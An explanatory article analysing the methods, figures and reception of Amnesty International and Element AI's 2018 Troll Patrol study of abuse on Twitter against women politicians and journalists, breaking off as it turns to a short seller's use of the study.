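# The Troll Patrol findings on abuse of women on Twitter

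## How the study was built, 2017 to 2018

The human rights organisation Amnesty International released *Troll Patrol*, a study of abuse on Twitter, with the company Element AI in December 2018. The study estimated that 7.1% of the 2017 tweets mentioning 778 women politicians and journalists in the UK and the US were problematic or abusive, or about 1.1 million tweets. The share of abusive tweets was 84% higher among mentions of black women than among mentions of white women.

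Both figures are estimates. Volunteers labelled a sample of the tweets, and Element AI scaled the result up to the whole year. Twitter, renamed X in 2023, is a platform for short public posts where users name or address one another by typing an account name. The study counted each appearance of any of the 778 women's account names as a "mention", so a tweet that named two of them counted as two mentions.

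### The two organisations and the earlier research

Amnesty International campaigns for human rights worldwide and is funded mainly by membership fees and public donations. Element AI, a Canadian company that sold artificial intelligence software to businesses, had a small team called AI for Good that worked for Amnesty without pay. Its leader, the mathematician and computer scientist Julien Cornebise, also ran the company's London office and had earlier volunteered for Amnesty on satellite images of Darfur. In ChangeMakers' *The People v Twitter Trolls* (2019), a podcast episode on the project, Cornebise explained that he had "no clue how to fix the world," but that Amnesty's staff had spent their careers on such problems and had a record of results. He thought his team could be most useful by letting them do the same work on a larger scale, and he wanted long partnerships for this rather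 than single projects.

The partnership built on a smaller study. In 2017 Amnesty and the consultancy Accenture held a weekend hackathon for data scientists and human rights researchers to measure abuse of women UK MPs. Searching for keywords failed because people also use swear words in friendly ways. Amnesty then commissioned a data scientist, Ekaterina Stambolieva, to build a classifier, a program that sorts tweets into abusive and not abusive. The study covered 177 MPs, according to Amnesty International UK's *Black and Asian women MPs abused more online*.

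The classifier flagged 25,688 of 900,223 tweets from 1 January to 8 June 2017, or 2.85%, as abusive. Almost half of the abuse in the six weeks before the general election was aimed at one MP, Diane Abbott. *We tracked 25,688 abusive tweets sent to women MPs* (Dhrodia, 2017) reports that only about 64% of the flagged tweets were truly abusive (the classifier's precision), and that the classifier caught only about 44% of the abusive tweets (its recall). Correcting for both gives 25,688 × 0.64 ÷ 0.44, or roughly 37,400 abusive tweets, which is 4.2% of the total. Amnesty published the lower, uncorrected number. The classifier was not accurate enough to replace human readers, but the 2018 study used it in a more limited role.

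The second forerunner, Amnesty International's *#ToxicTwitter* (2018), was a qualitative report published on 21 March. Researchers interviewed 86 women and non-binary people in the UK and the US, including 37 young women in focus groups, and drew on a survey with 162 responses and an Ipsos MORI poll of 500 women in each of eight countries. Amnesty concluded that Twitter was failing to investigate and answer reports of abuse adequately and openly, and that many women were censoring themselves or leaving as a result. But the interviews could not show how common the abuse was. Amnesty had asked Twitter for data on user reports and content moderation in a January 2018 letter and at meetings in February and March, and the company refused each time.

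With Troll Patrol, Amnesty tried to produce some of the missing data itself. Its technology and human rights team had only three people and could not handle millions of tweets, but Amnesty had supporters who wanted to do more than sign petitions. Since 2016 it had run Amnesty Decoders, an online platform that splits large research tasks into small pieces for volunteers. In earlier projects, volunteers had looked for burned villages in satellite images and read reports of oil spills in the Niger Delta. Milena Marin of Amnesty told ChangeMakers that judging tweets was harder because people interpret abuse differently.

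The study was also meant to support a planned media campaign to make companies like Twitter spend more on tackling abuse. The Element AI team and Marin described it as the campaign's main research basis in their technical paper, *A large-scale crowd-sourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (Delisle, Kalaitzis and colleagues, 2019).

### What the volunteers judged

The results depend on two definitions. The study counted a tweet as abusive if it broke Twitter's own rules. Such tweets include those that promote violence against people or threaten them because of race, ethnicity, national origin, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity, religion, age, disability or serious disease. Amnesty's examples include physical and sexual threats, wishes for someone's death, repeated slurs, racist and sexist tropes, and other degrading content. In one of the milder examples,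 the sender insults a woman, tells her to shut up and wants someone to gag her.

A problematic tweet is hurtful or hostile, especially if the sender repeats it, but less intense than an abusive one. It may reinforce a harmful stereotype about a group. In one example, the sender tells a woman to be a good girl and go and wash the dishes. Amnesty International acknowledged that such tweets may be legitimate speech that Twitter would have no duty to remove, but included them because their cumulative effect can silence people. Although the definition gives weight to repetition, volunteers judged one anonymised tweet at a time and could hardly know whether the sender had sent the woman similar messages before.

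Volunteers first watched a video tutorial. They then saw a tweet with the account names hidden and answered up to three questions:

1. Does the tweet contain problematic or abusive content? (No, Problematic or Abusive.)
2. If it does, what type? The named types were sexism or misogyny, racism, homophobia or transphobia, ethnic or religious slurs, physical threats and sexual threats. The guidance also described an "other" category, for instance for attacks on a woman's disability or legal status.
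3. What is the medium of the abuse, such as text or an image? This question was optional.

Volunteers could consult the definitions and examples at any time, and could discuss difficult tweets with each other and with Amnesty's researchers on a forum. After each "Abusive" answer, they saw a message suggesting a break. Several people judged each tweet, with a target of three.

Three experts labelled a much smaller set as a check on the volunteers. Two worked for Amnesty, one as its researcher on online abuse against women and the other as manager of the Troll Patrol project. The third was an outside specialist.

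### From 14.5 million tweets to a sample

Delisle and colleagues started from women in the UK Parliament and the US Congress, and women journalists at seven news organisations chosen for a range of political leanings: Breitbart, the *Daily Mail*, *The Sun*, *The Guardian*, *The New York Times*, gal-dem and PinkNews. Each woman needed an active, public account with fewer than a million followers. The follower limit excluded a few of the most prominent politicians. Of the 582 journalists the paper lists, 278 were from *The New York Times* and nine from PinkNews. The results describe only the women selected, not women on Twitter in general.

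In 2017, 14.5 million tweets mentioned at least one of the women in the study. Element AI had access to Twitter's full stream of tweets through Crimson Hexagon, a social media analytics company, but could take a random sample of no more than 10,000 a day. This produced 2.2 million tweets, or about 6,000 a day. Part of the shortfall arose because Amnesty International did not collect the tweets until March 2018, by which time some had been deleted and everything from suspended or disabled accounts was gone. Amnesty inferred that the true scale of abuse was higher than its estimate. That must be true of the number of abusive tweets, but it is true of the percentage only if abusive tweets disappeared more often than ordinary ones, which is likely but which the study could not test.

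The daily limit also distorted the sample. A day when the women received 80,000 mentions and a day with 20,000 could each contribute at most 10,000 tweets, so busy days, when a pile-on might be under way, would be underrepresented. Element AI corrected this by drawing 215,000 tweets from the 2.2 million in proportion to each day's real volume, so that a day with 40,000 tweets supplied about 590.

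This set of 215,000 tweets was representative, but most of them were harmless. Labelling only these would have wasted much of the volunteers' effort, and the small number of abusive tweets would have made any estimate about them unstable. So the team added 60,000 tweets that the 2017 classifier had flagged as likely to be abusive. The classifier used naive Bayes, a simple method that scores a text by its words and ignores how they fit together. The enriched sample contained 275,000 tweets, the most the team calculated that volunteers could label, based on the labelling speed in a pilot study, the length of the campaign and the expected number of volunteers.

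An enriched sample overstates abuse by design. Importance weighting undoes this by counting each tweet more or less heavily, according to a simple ratio:

*weight = share of this kind of tweet in the population ÷ share of this kind of tweet in the sample*

The study defined a tweet's "kind" by its date and whether the classifier flagged it. Crimson Hexagon supplied the total number of tweets for each day, and the team estimated the flagged share from the 2.2 million tweets. The estimated rate of abuse is the sum of the abusive tweets' weights divided by the sum of all the weights.

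In a hypothetical example, the classifier flags 10% of 10,000 tweets. The enriched sample holds 280 flagged and 720 unflagged tweets, and readers find 30% of the flagged tweets and 5% of the unflagged ones abusive.

| | Share of population | Share of sample | Weight | Abusive tweets in sample | Abusive tweets after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10% | 28% | 0.357 | 84 | 30 |
| Unflagged | 90% | 72% | 1.25 | 36 | 45 |
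| Total | 100% | 100% | | 120 | 75 |

The raw rate is 120 in 1,000, or 12%. The weighted rate is 75 in 1,000, or 7.5%, which is exactly the true rate in the population (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05). The classifier in this example is poor. About 70% of the tweets it flags are not abusive, and it misses more than half of the abusive ones. This does not bias the weighted rate, because human readers decide which tweets are abusive and the classifier only affects how likely a tweet is to be sampled. However, each abusive tweet that the classifier missed counts three and a half times as much as one that it flagged, so a few odd judgements among the unflagged tweets can shift the weighted rate.

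### From the labels to 7.1%

Amnesty and Element AI gave differing accounts of the last step. The press release (Amnesty International, 2018) referred to "advanced data science and machine learning techniques", which suggests that a trained classifier labelled the millions of tweets that no volunteer had seen. But the published rate of problematic or abusive tweets, 1 in 14, does not fit direct use of the classifier that Element AI trained on the volunteers' labels. By Amnesty's own account, that classifier marked 2 in every 14 tweets as problematic or abusive. The technical paper, with figures from August 2018, also describes running classifiers over the unlabelled tweets as future work, for which the team first needed better precision.

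Amnesty International wrote in the findings that Element AI had extrapolated from "a subset of the Decoders and experts' categorization". The Decoders were the volunteers, so Element AI appears to have used both volunteer and expert labels, though the quoted phrase doesn't give the proportions.

The clearest account of the 2018 method is in *Troll Patrol India* (2020), in which Amnesty International India reused it to study 95 Indian women politicians. The analysts counted every volunteer's answer as a vote and averaged the votes over all tweets, rather than first classifying each tweet by majority. If 30% of readers call each of ten tweets abusive, the method counts three abusive tweets, the same as if all readers had agreed that three were abusive and seven were not. A majority rule would count none. Amnesty International India argued that a majority rule discards the minority's perception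 of abuse, whereas counting a tweet as abusive after a single vote would exaggerate it.

The 7.1% figure is therefore most probably a weighted average of volunteers' individual votes. The expert set, at a thousand tweets or fewer, was too small to support the breakdowns by race, profession, political leaning and type of abuse that Amnesty published. Still, the experts marked 1 tweet in 14, the same as the published rate, so Element AI may have adjusted the volunteers' figures towards the experts'. Such an adjustment could have mattered, because the precision and recall that Delisle and colleagues reported for the volunteers imply that their majority votes marked about 1.3 times as many tweets as the experts' did. It is unclear from the findings, the press releases and the technical paper whether Element AI made any such correction, which subset of labels it used, and whether the trained classifier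 contributed at all. Amnesty referred readers to a separate methodology note for such details, and its Indian section cites that note for the vote-counting rule.

If the reading is right, the 1.1 million figure roughly reflects how often a reader shown one of these tweets would call it problematic or abusive, not how many of the tweets most readers would describe that way.

The published total of 1.1 million counts mentions rather than tweets, so it is higher than the 1.03 million obtained by taking 7.1% of 14.5 million tweets. In the August data, 157,000 tweets contained 167,000 mentions. At the same ratio, 14.5 million tweets would contain about 15.4 million mentions, and 7.1% of those is 1.09 million. Amnesty's separate estimates for politicians (867,136) and journalists (225,766) also add up to 1.09 million.

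### Where the documents disagree

Some of the differences between the documents are probably due to their dates. By August 2018, 4,537 volunteers had labelled 157,000 tweets at least once and given 337,000 labels in all. The December findings have more than 6,500 volunteers and a larger number of tweets, and further months of labelling could explain both increases. The later volunteer count may also include people who never labelled anything, because Amnesty wrote in the press release that 6,500 people "signed up". Marin later gave a figure of 631,000 tweets analysed, which is more than twice the size of the whole sample, so she was almost certainly counting labels. Volunteers gave 2,500 hours, or about 14 seconds for each of those labels.

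Timing may also explain the discrepancy in the size of the expert set, though less well. Delisle and colleagues describe drawing 500 tweets that automated tools had marked as likely to be abusive and 500 from the rest, but say that experts labelled 568. The figure in the findings is 1,000. The experts may not have finished when the team wrote the main text, but a diagram caption in the same paper also has 1,000, and Delisle and colleagues do not comment on the difference.

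In December, Amnesty published two different counts of labelled tweets. The international press release and Amnesty International UK's *Women abused on Twitter every 30 seconds* (2018) both give 228,000, while the findings give 288,000 "unique tweets". These were released at the same time, so later work cannot explain the difference, and one figure presumably has a wrong digit. The lower figure is more likely to be correct, because 288,000 is more than the 275,000 tweets the team had selected for labelling, but Amnesty may have added tweets after that selection. The effect on the 7.1% would be small either way.

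The discrepancy in the number of women is more troublesome, because it affects whom the percentages describe. The groups in the technical paper's appendix add up to 909: 220 British MPs, 107 members of Congress and 582 journalists. Amnesty's total of 778 consists of 324 politicians and 454 journalists. The appendix mentions three members of Congress with too many followers. If the 107 still includes them, removing them would reduce the number of politicians from 327 to 324. Also removing the one British MP excluded for the same reason would give 323, the number Amnesty International India later used for the 2018 study. The difference of 128 journalists remains unexplained. Some may have had no active public account, but the appendix describes having one as a condition for being listed.

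## What the December 2018 figures show

Amnesty's separate totals for politicians and journalists add up to 1,092,902 problematic or abusive mentions in 2017, or one every 29 seconds across the whole group. The average woman in the group received about four a day.

The publicity was less precise on this point. Amnesty International UK titled its press release "Women abused on Twitter every 30 seconds", which could refer to women on Twitter in general. Milena Marin was more exact when she told ChangeMakers that every 30 seconds "one of the women in our group was abused", but most of the mentions she counted were problematic rather than abusive.

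### Mentions, tweets and the abusive part

Amnesty did not explain why the total is more than 7.1% of the 14.5 million tweets, but the figures for the two professions support the inference that the difference comes from counting mentions rather than tweets. Dividing each profession's total by its published rate (7.12% for politicians, 7.0% for journalists) gives 12.2 million mentions of politicians and 3.2 million of journalists. Together that is 15.4 million mentions, or about 1.06 per tweet, the same ratio as in the labelled tweets.

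Abusive tweets alone made up 1.27% of tweets mentioning the politicians and 1.2% of those mentioning the journalists. Together, that was about 193,000 abusive tweets in the year, or an average of one every 2.7 minutes.

| | Politicians | Journalists | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 324 | 454 | 778 |
| All mentions (inferred) | 12.2 million | 3.2 million | 15.4 million |
| Problematic or abusive mentions | 867,136 | 225,766 | 1,092,902 |
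| Abusive mentions only (inferred) | 155,000 | 39,000 | 193,000 |
| Problematic or abusive mentions per woman | 2,676 | 497 | 1,405 |

More than four fifths of the 1.1 million tweets were problematic, and much of the later argument about the study was over whether to count them. *1 in Every 9 Tweets That Women MPs Receive Is Abusive* (2025) describes a similar mix, in which levels of outright violence and misogyny are low but rude and disrespectful language is common.

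The average politician received more than five times as many problematic or abusive mentions as the average journalist, almost entirely because politicians were mentioned more often. People mentioned the average politician about 37,600 times in the year and the average journalist about 7,100 times. The share of mentions that were problematic or abusive was nearly the same for both groups.

### Results by ethnicity

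The share of problematic and abusive tweets varied more between ethnic groups than between professions. The last column here adds the two published columns.

| | Problematic | Abusive | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.6% | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| Latinx | 4.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Asian | 5.7% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Mixed | 5.8% | 1.3% | 7.1% |
| Black | 8.9% | 2.2% | 11.1% |

The 84% figure is right for abusive tweets. These made up 2.2% of mentions of black women and 1.2% of mentions of white women, so the rate was 83% higher for black women. Rounding can explain the one-point difference from 84%. For problematic tweets, Amnesty put the gap at 60%. For both categories together, the gap is 63%, or 66% using the 6.7% that Amnesty gives elsewhere for white women, and rounding cannot explain the difference from 84%.

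Amnesty's documents disagree about which category the 84% belongs to. In the findings, Amnesty International attached it to abusive tweets in the chart and the text around it, but to "abusive or problematic" tweets in the opening summary. The international press release, Amnesty International's *Crowdsourced Twitter study reveals shocking scale of online abuse against women*, has the summary's wording. It adds that one in ten tweets mentioning black women was abusive or problematic, compared with one in fifteen for white women. But one in ten is only 50% more than one in fifteen, so a reader could have spotted the mistake from the press release alone. (At 11.1%, "one in nine" would have been closer.)

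Amnesty also reported that women of colour as a whole were 34% more likely than white women to be mentioned in such tweets, though here too the category of tweet changes from one passage to another. In either category, the difference comes almost entirely from black women. Asian and mixed-race women had nearly the same rates as white women, and Latinx women had lower rates. For the combined rate to be 34% higher, black women must have received a large share of the group's mentions, probably a third or more.

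Latinx women had the lowest overall rate of abuse but were 81% more likely than white women to receive physical threats. Asian women were 70% more likely than white women to be mentioned in tweets containing ethnic, racial or religious slurs. Amnesty wrote that most of the abuse of black women was racist, "70% more than white women". If this is the difference in the rate of racist abuse, it is smaller than the 84% difference for abusive tweets in general, which would be strange. Amnesty may have meant that racism made up a larger share of the abuse of black women.

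These comparisons by type are much less reliable than the overall rates. Threats against Latinx women were a small part of an already small number of tweets, and the findings don't include the counts or margins of error. Volunteers also often disagreed on the type of abuse. Delisle and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.26 on whether a tweet was problematic or abusive and only 0.16 on the type.

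### Results by political leaning

Amnesty found that abuse of women "cuts across the political spectrum", but the rates on each side were far from equal.

| | Problematic | Abusive | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning politicians | 6.27% | 1.35% | 7.62% |
| Right-leaning politicians | 5.07% | 1.12% | 6.19% |
| Left-leaning journalists | 5.44% | 1.13% | 6.57% |
| Right-leaning journalists | 8.80% | 1.98% | 10.78% |

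Politicians in left-leaning parties, such as Labour and the Democrats, had a rate 23% higher than those in right-leaning ones. Among journalists, by contrast, women at right-leaning outlets such as the *Daily Mail*, *The Sun* and Breitbart had a rate 64% higher than women at left-leaning ones such as *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. This gap is about as large as the one between black and white women for the two categories combined, but Amnesty left it out of the press releases.

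For the two professions combined, Amnesty reported that women on the left received 15% more abuse than women on the right. This figure mostly reflects the politicians, because right-leaning journalists received few mentions. The rates were 10.78% for right-leaning journalists and 6.57% for left-leaning ones, and these average 7.0% only if the right-leaning group received about a tenth of all journalists' mentions. A handful of much-attacked columnists could therefore have produced most of the 64% gap between the two rates. Amnesty also classified each woman by her party or employer rather than her own views, a method it called crude, so a conservative columnist at *The New York Times* would count as left-leaning.

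### How much a few women can shift a rate

All these percentages are rates per mention, so a woman with 500,000 mentions counts a hundred times as much as one with 5,000. Suppose one woman received half of all mentions of black women, and 15.5% of those were problematic or abusive. The group's rate would then be 11.1%, as in the study, even if every other black woman had the same 6.7% rate as white women.

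Amnesty's 2017 research on women MPs shows that this is a realistic concern. Diane Abbott received 31.61% of all the abuse over the whole period, and Dhrodia reports that the classifier marked 8,121 of the 140,057 tweets mentioning her as abusive. That is 5.8%, compared with about 2.3% for the other tweets in the sample. The averages per MP changed completely depending on whether she was included:

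| | Abusive tweets per MP |
|---|---|
| Black women MPs, with Abbott | 2,781 |
| Black women MPs, without Abbott | 81 |
| White women MPs | 92 |
| Asian women MPs | 132 |

Without Abbott, black women MPs received slightly less abuse than white women MPs. The two averages for black MPs imply that the group had only about three members. Amnesty International UK acknowledged that the tweets to Abbott "dramatically skew the overall results", but said the other 19 black, Asian and minority ethnic women MPs still received 35% more abusive tweets than their white colleagues. Given the averages above, that gap must come mainly from the Asian MPs.

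The selection rules for the 2018 study would have included Abbott, unless hers was the one British MP's account excluded for having too many followers. Her share of the mentions was probably smaller than in 2017, because the later study also covered American politicians and journalists in both countries. But neither the findings nor the technical paper contains a rate for black women without her, or without any other woman with a very large number of mentions, so it is unclear how much of the 84% applies to black women in the study generally.

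Amnesty did test whether abuse was concentrated on a few women when it repeated the study in India. Amnesty International's *New Study Shows Shocking Scale of Abuse on Twitter Against Women Politicians* (2020) reports that the ten most-mentioned of the 95 politicians received 74.1% of all mentions and 79.9% of the problematic or abusive ones. Their average rate of problematic or abusive mentions was 14.8%, compared with 10.8% for the others. In that study, the women whose mentions counted most towards the overall rate also tended to have higher rates.

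Independent research suggests that the racial gap is not simply due to one or two people. For *Hate Speech in the Political Discourse on Social Media*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2022) collected 8.4 million replies to tweets that members of the US Congress posted between January and July 2021. They took at most 250 replies to each tweet, which limited the influence of any single pile-on. They used a classifier to identify hateful replies and a statistical model to control for party, gender, age, time in office, the tone of the original tweet and differences between individual politicians. The odds that a reply was hateful were 41% higher for people of colour than for white members, and the gap was larger among Democrats than among Republicans. The study included men, measured only hate speech and treated all people of colour as one group, so it supports a general racial gap but not Amnesty's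 specific figure for black women.

### Assigned ethnicity, missing tweets and public figures

Amnesty's researchers assigned each woman to an ethnic group using official sources such as diversity studies, as well as public profiles, articles and Wikipedia pages. They warned that the women might describe themselves differently. Random misclassification usually makes groups look more alike, so it is more likely to hide a gap than to create one. In a small group, though, moving one prominent woman to another category could noticeably change both groups' rates. Amnesty did not repeat the analysis for religion, sexual orientation or gender identity.

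The tweets that had disappeared before March 2018 could also have affected the comparisons between groups. If Twitter removed openly racist tweets more often than other abuse, the surviving tweets understate the gap in abuse between black and white women. If it acted faster on reports from well-known women, their measured rates of abuse are too low relative to other women's. Amnesty had no record of the missing tweets, so it could not check either possibility.

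The women were also all public figures, and Amnesty cautioned that the results would probably differ for other professions, other countries or the wider population. Its only data on women in general came from its earlier poll in eight countries. ChangeMakers reported that 23% of women in that poll had experienced online abuse or harassment, and 33% in the US. These are shares of women who had ever experienced abuse, so they can't be compared with a share of tweets.

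### Comparisons with men

Amnesty studied only women, so its figures cannot show whether women receive more abuse than men. Most research comparing the two finds that they receive similar amounts of abuse or that men receive somewhat more.

The largest British comparison comes from the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. Burke-Moore, Williams and Bright (2024), in *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse*, used classifiers to label 45.5 million tweets sent to 4,602 MPs, journalists and footballers between 2021 and 2023. They defined abuse broadly, including insults and mockery. They found that 11.4% of tweets to male MPs were abusive, compared with 9.4% for female MPs. For journalists the figures were 7.3% for men and 6.8% for women. After allowing for followers, activity and the number of tweets received, male MPs received 26% more abusive tweets, and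 male journalists 22% more, than their female counterparts.

Part of that difference may come from the classifiers. The MP classifier caught 65% of the abuse aimed at men but only 56% of the abuse aimed at women. Correcting the raw rates for precision and recall, as Dhrodia did for the 2017 study, gives roughly 12.5% for male MPs and 11.2% for female MPs, and about 7.0% for male journalists and 6.8% for female journalists. This rough adjustment narrows the gap among MPs and nearly closes it among journalists.

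A few prominent people can also distort comparisons between men and women. Half of the abuse of male MPs in the Turing data went to 2.1% of them, or about eight men. *What makes a target*, an earlier study of British MPs, found little difference between the sexes after excluding the two party leaders, Jeremy Corbyn and Theresa May. Rheault, Rayment and Musulan (2019) studied 2.2 million messages to Canadian politicians and US senators and found that women received more incivility than men, but only among highly visible politicians. Many of the women in Amnesty's study held national office, so this finding may apply to some of them.

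Lühiste, Praet and colleagues (2025) studied the period closest to Amnesty's in *When Does Fame Not Matter?*, using 23 million tweets to politicians in Germany, Spain, the UK and the US from 2014 and 2016–17. They found little consistent difference between men and women in the proportion of uncivil tweets, but women received more attacks on their identity. Lühiste told Newcastle University (2025) that abusive messages to female candidates typically contain more moral judgements, such as "shameful" and "hypocrite", than those to male candidates.

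Jarman (2026) also found that online abuse of women and men differs mainly in content. *Clicks and Stones* analysed three million mentions of US state representatives. Highly visible women received about as much general hostility as men but twice as much gender-specific abuse, such as slurs and comments on their appearance. Jarman argues that this explains why women politicians report worse treatment than earlier counts of hostile messages suggest.

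Peña-Fernández, Peña-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Shooting the Messenger?*, found something similar among journalists in Spain. They examined 60,684 replies to 100 journalists and 100 media outlets around the general election of July 2023. Men and women journalists received similar amounts of harassment, but 13.15% of the harassment of women was sexist, compared with 2.69% of the harassment of men. These percentages are based on only 28 sexist messages to women and 13 to men.

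The evidence on content is mixed. In the Turing data, slurs about identity appeared in 5.9% of the abuse of male MPs and 4.9% of the abuse of female MPs. But that measure covers slurs against any group, while Jarman and the Spanish researchers looked specifically at gender. Solovev and Pröllochs found more hate speech in replies to women in Congress than to men, but the difference was small. Hateful replies averaged about 2% of the total, and their share was 7.71% higher for women, which is roughly one or two extra hateful replies in every thousand.

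## How the press, investors and Twitter reacted, December 2018 to 2026

When Amnesty published Troll Patrol on 18 December 2018, reporters could work from its short press releases or its longer findings. Most of the qualifications, including those about legitimate speech and deleted tweets, were only in the findings. The number of tweets an article reports suggests which document the reporter used, because the figure was 228,000 in the releases and 288,000 in the findings.

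### Press coverage

The *Columbia Journalism Review*, a magazine about the press, covered the study the next day in Mathew Ingram's *Every 30 seconds, a female journalist or politician is harassed on Twitter* (2018), which put the number of tweets at almost 300,000. Ingram explained the difference between abusive and problematic tweets, and quoted Amnesty's admission that problematic ones "may qualify as legitimate speech". He also noted that the missing tweets could make the true rate higher. But he wrote that women of color were 84% more likely to be mentioned in abusive or harassing tweets, which was Amnesty's figure for black women. Its figure for all women of color was 34%.

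"Harassed", in Ingram's headline, is a strong word for some of the problematic tweets behind the 30-second figure. The interval also depends on how many women Amnesty chose to study. If it had studied twice as many women, mentioned just as often and in the same way, the figure would have been one such tweet every 15 seconds, though no individual woman would have received more. Ingram did limit his headline to journalists and politicians. Amnesty International UK's headline had no such limit, and its press release opened by saying that people had sent 1.1 million such tweets "to women last year".

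Amnesty's wording led to another mistake. Packt, a publisher of programming books, wrote in its article *Troll Patrol Report* that Amnesty and Element AI surveyed 778 journalists and politicians and analysed the abuse "qualitatively". This implies that the women described their experiences to researchers, although the study measured tweets. Amnesty wrote in the findings that it "surveyed millions of tweets", but the UK press release referred to "the 778 women surveyed".

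*Amnesty International report reveals that Twitter is a 'toxic place' for women* (Oded, 2018) replaced "abusive or problematic" with "hate speech" and stated that black women journalists and politicians were 84% more likely to be its target. This wording omits the milder category, problematic tweets, but it is closer to the data than Amnesty's press release, because the 84% figure applies only to abusive tweets and Amnesty's definition of those closely follows Twitter's ban on hateful conduct. The two differ in that Amnesty's examples of abuse include threats and death wishes that need not refer to a woman's race or gender.

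The *Financial Times* quoted Milena Marin's strongest comment, that racism, misogyny and homophobia flourish on Twitter "basically unchecked". The study could not test this claim because Amnesty had no record of the tweets Twitter had already removed, which might have been a tenth of the abusive tweets or most of them.

### Twitter's reply and the word "problematic"

Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's head of legal, policy and trust and safety, responded for the company. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amnesty Intl. finds high levels of online abuse of women on Twitter* quotes two sentences of her statement. "Abuse, malicious automation, and manipulation detract from the health of Twitter," she said, and the company was "committed to holding ourselves publicly accountable toward progress in this regard." CJR credited the statement to *Wired*, where Emily Dreyfuss had covered the study, and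 paraphrased the first sentence as if it concerned only abuse, though Gadde had also named malicious automation and manipulation. In the two sentences, she didn't mention women, dispute Amnesty's figures, or set a target or date. Her statement came about a week after Twitter first published figures on how it enforced its rules.

After Amnesty shared its findings with Twitter, the company asked it to clarify the definition of "problematic", citing the need to protect free expression and to keep policies "clearly and narrowly drafted" (Amnesty International 2018, press release). Tech.co's *Amnesty International Study Highlights Misogyny and Racism on Twitter* reported both the request and Amnesty's assurance that it did not want to force Twitter to remove content.

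Amnesty argued that a measure of hostility could be broader than a rule against it, because even tweets that Twitter should allow could cumulatively silence women. Marin said that the project "isn't about policing Twitter or forcing it to remove content" and asked the company to be more open instead. In the findings, Amnesty added that Twitter had promised to improve the "health" of public conversation, a goal that covers more than rule-breaking, and suggested that the tweets labelled problematic would help Twitter pursue it.

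Both sides were defending free expression. Twitter was concerned about people whose tweets might be removed under a vague rule, and Amnesty was concerned about women who post less or leave because of the tweets they receive. Moderators need a rule they can apply to each tweet, while a study only needs a reasonable estimate of how common such tweets are. Amnesty could therefore use a looser category than Twitter, provided it kept the two rates separate.

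It did not always do so. In the press release containing her assurance about removal, Marin criticised Twitter's "failure to crack down on this problem" straight after the combined figure of 1.1 million abusive or problematic mentions. Most of those mentions were problematic rather than abusive. The roughly 193,000 abusive ones are the better measure of how much rule-breaking content Twitter had left online.

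The argument about cumulative effect depends on how many such tweets each woman receives. The average politician in the study received about seven a day across both categories, and the average journalist between one and two. Troll Patrol did not examine how the women reacted, so Amnesty's evidence that such tweets silence people comes from its earlier interviews and polls.

Amnesty shared some of Twitter's concern when it came to automated moderation. It warned that a classifier set to catch more abuse would also catch legitimate speech. It cited Google's campaign against extremist material, announced in June 2017, in which automated systems accidentally removed hundreds of thousands of YouTube videos uploaded by journalists, investigators and human rights organisations. Amnesty kept the category after Twitter's request, and volunteers applied the same two labels in Amnesty International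 India's *Troll Patrol India Findings* (2020).

### How consistently readers applied the labels

The study's own data show how far readers agreed on the labels. Delisle and colleagues measured the volunteers' agreement on about 73,000 tweets that had at least three labels each. On the choice between "No", "Problematic" and "Abusive", the three experts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, compared with the volunteers' 0.26. The measure corrects for agreement by chance:

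*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

The correction matters because most tweets are harmless. Two people who labelled tweets at random, using each label as often as in the published results, would agree 87% of the time, because both would nearly always choose "No". At the same rates, a kappa of 0.26 means 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 means 94%.

Agreement is much lower on tweets marked as not harmless. If there were only two labels, harmless and not harmless, and kappa stayed the same, a second volunteer would confirm only about 31% of the tweets that a first volunteer had marked as not harmless. Among the experts, the figure would be about 57%. These percentages are approximate because merging the categories could change kappa.

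Delisle and colleagues also measured agreement with the intra-class correlation, which treats "Problematic" as halfway between "No" and "Abusive". A disagreement between "No" and "Abusive" therefore counts as more serious than one between neighbouring labels. The volunteers scored 0.35 and the experts 0.70. Both scores are higher than the kappas, which suggests that readers who disagreed tended to choose neighbouring labels, one of which is always "Problematic".

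This partly supports Twitter's complaint that the category was unclear. But a middle category always leads to such disagreements, and Twitter's own rules were supposed to mark its upper limit. Delisle and colleagues did not publish a separate kappa for each label, so it is impossible to tell whether readers found "problematic" harder to apply than "abusive". The experts' higher agreement suggests that people who know the definitions well can apply them more consistently, but two of the three experts worked for Amnesty, and outside specialists might agree less.

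The team also compared the volunteers with the experts directly. For this test it merged problematic and abusive tweets and took the majority vote of three volunteers. Measured against the experts' majority, the volunteers had a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.53. If the experts would mark 71 of 1,000 typical tweets, those figures give the following result:

| | Marked by experts | Not marked by experts | Total |
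|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by volunteers | 38 | 54 | 92 |
| Not marked by volunteers | 33 | 875 | 908 |
| Total | 71 | 929 | 1,000 |

The volunteers and the experts agree on 913 of the 1,000 tweets, but of the 125 tweets that at least one group marks, both mark only 38. A volunteer majority is therefore weak evidence about any single tweet. The experts would not mark most of the tweets it marks, so a platform could not fairly remove a tweet or suspend an account on that basis.

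An average over many tweets is more reliable, because the 54 extra tweets partly offset the 33 missed ones. The volunteers mark 92 tweets instead of 71, which would turn a rate of 7.1% into 9.2%. Labelling more tweets would not close this gap. In a random sample of 100,000 tweets, chance would usually shift a rate of 7.1% by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the volunteers' tendency to mark more tweets than the experts would still add about two points. The exact size of that tendency is uncertain, because the expert set had only 568 tweets. It would also differ somewhat for an average of individual votes, the method Amnesty probably used.

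Mislabelled tweets, like errors in assigning ethnicity, usually make differences between groups look smaller. If the experts would mark 6% of the tweets mentioning one group of women and 12% of those mentioning another, volunteers with the error rates in the table would mark 8.6% and 11.5%, shrinking the gap from 100% to 33%. Errors like these would also shrink the gap between black and white women. But they could exaggerate it if volunteers recognised racist abuse more easily than other kinds, which is plausible because slurs are often obvious. The expert set was too small to check this.

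### The Citron note and Twitter's shares

Two days after the release, the American investor Andrew Left used the study to argue that Twitter's shares were worth far less than their market price. Left, who published as Citron Research, was known as a short seller, someone who bets that a share price will fall.

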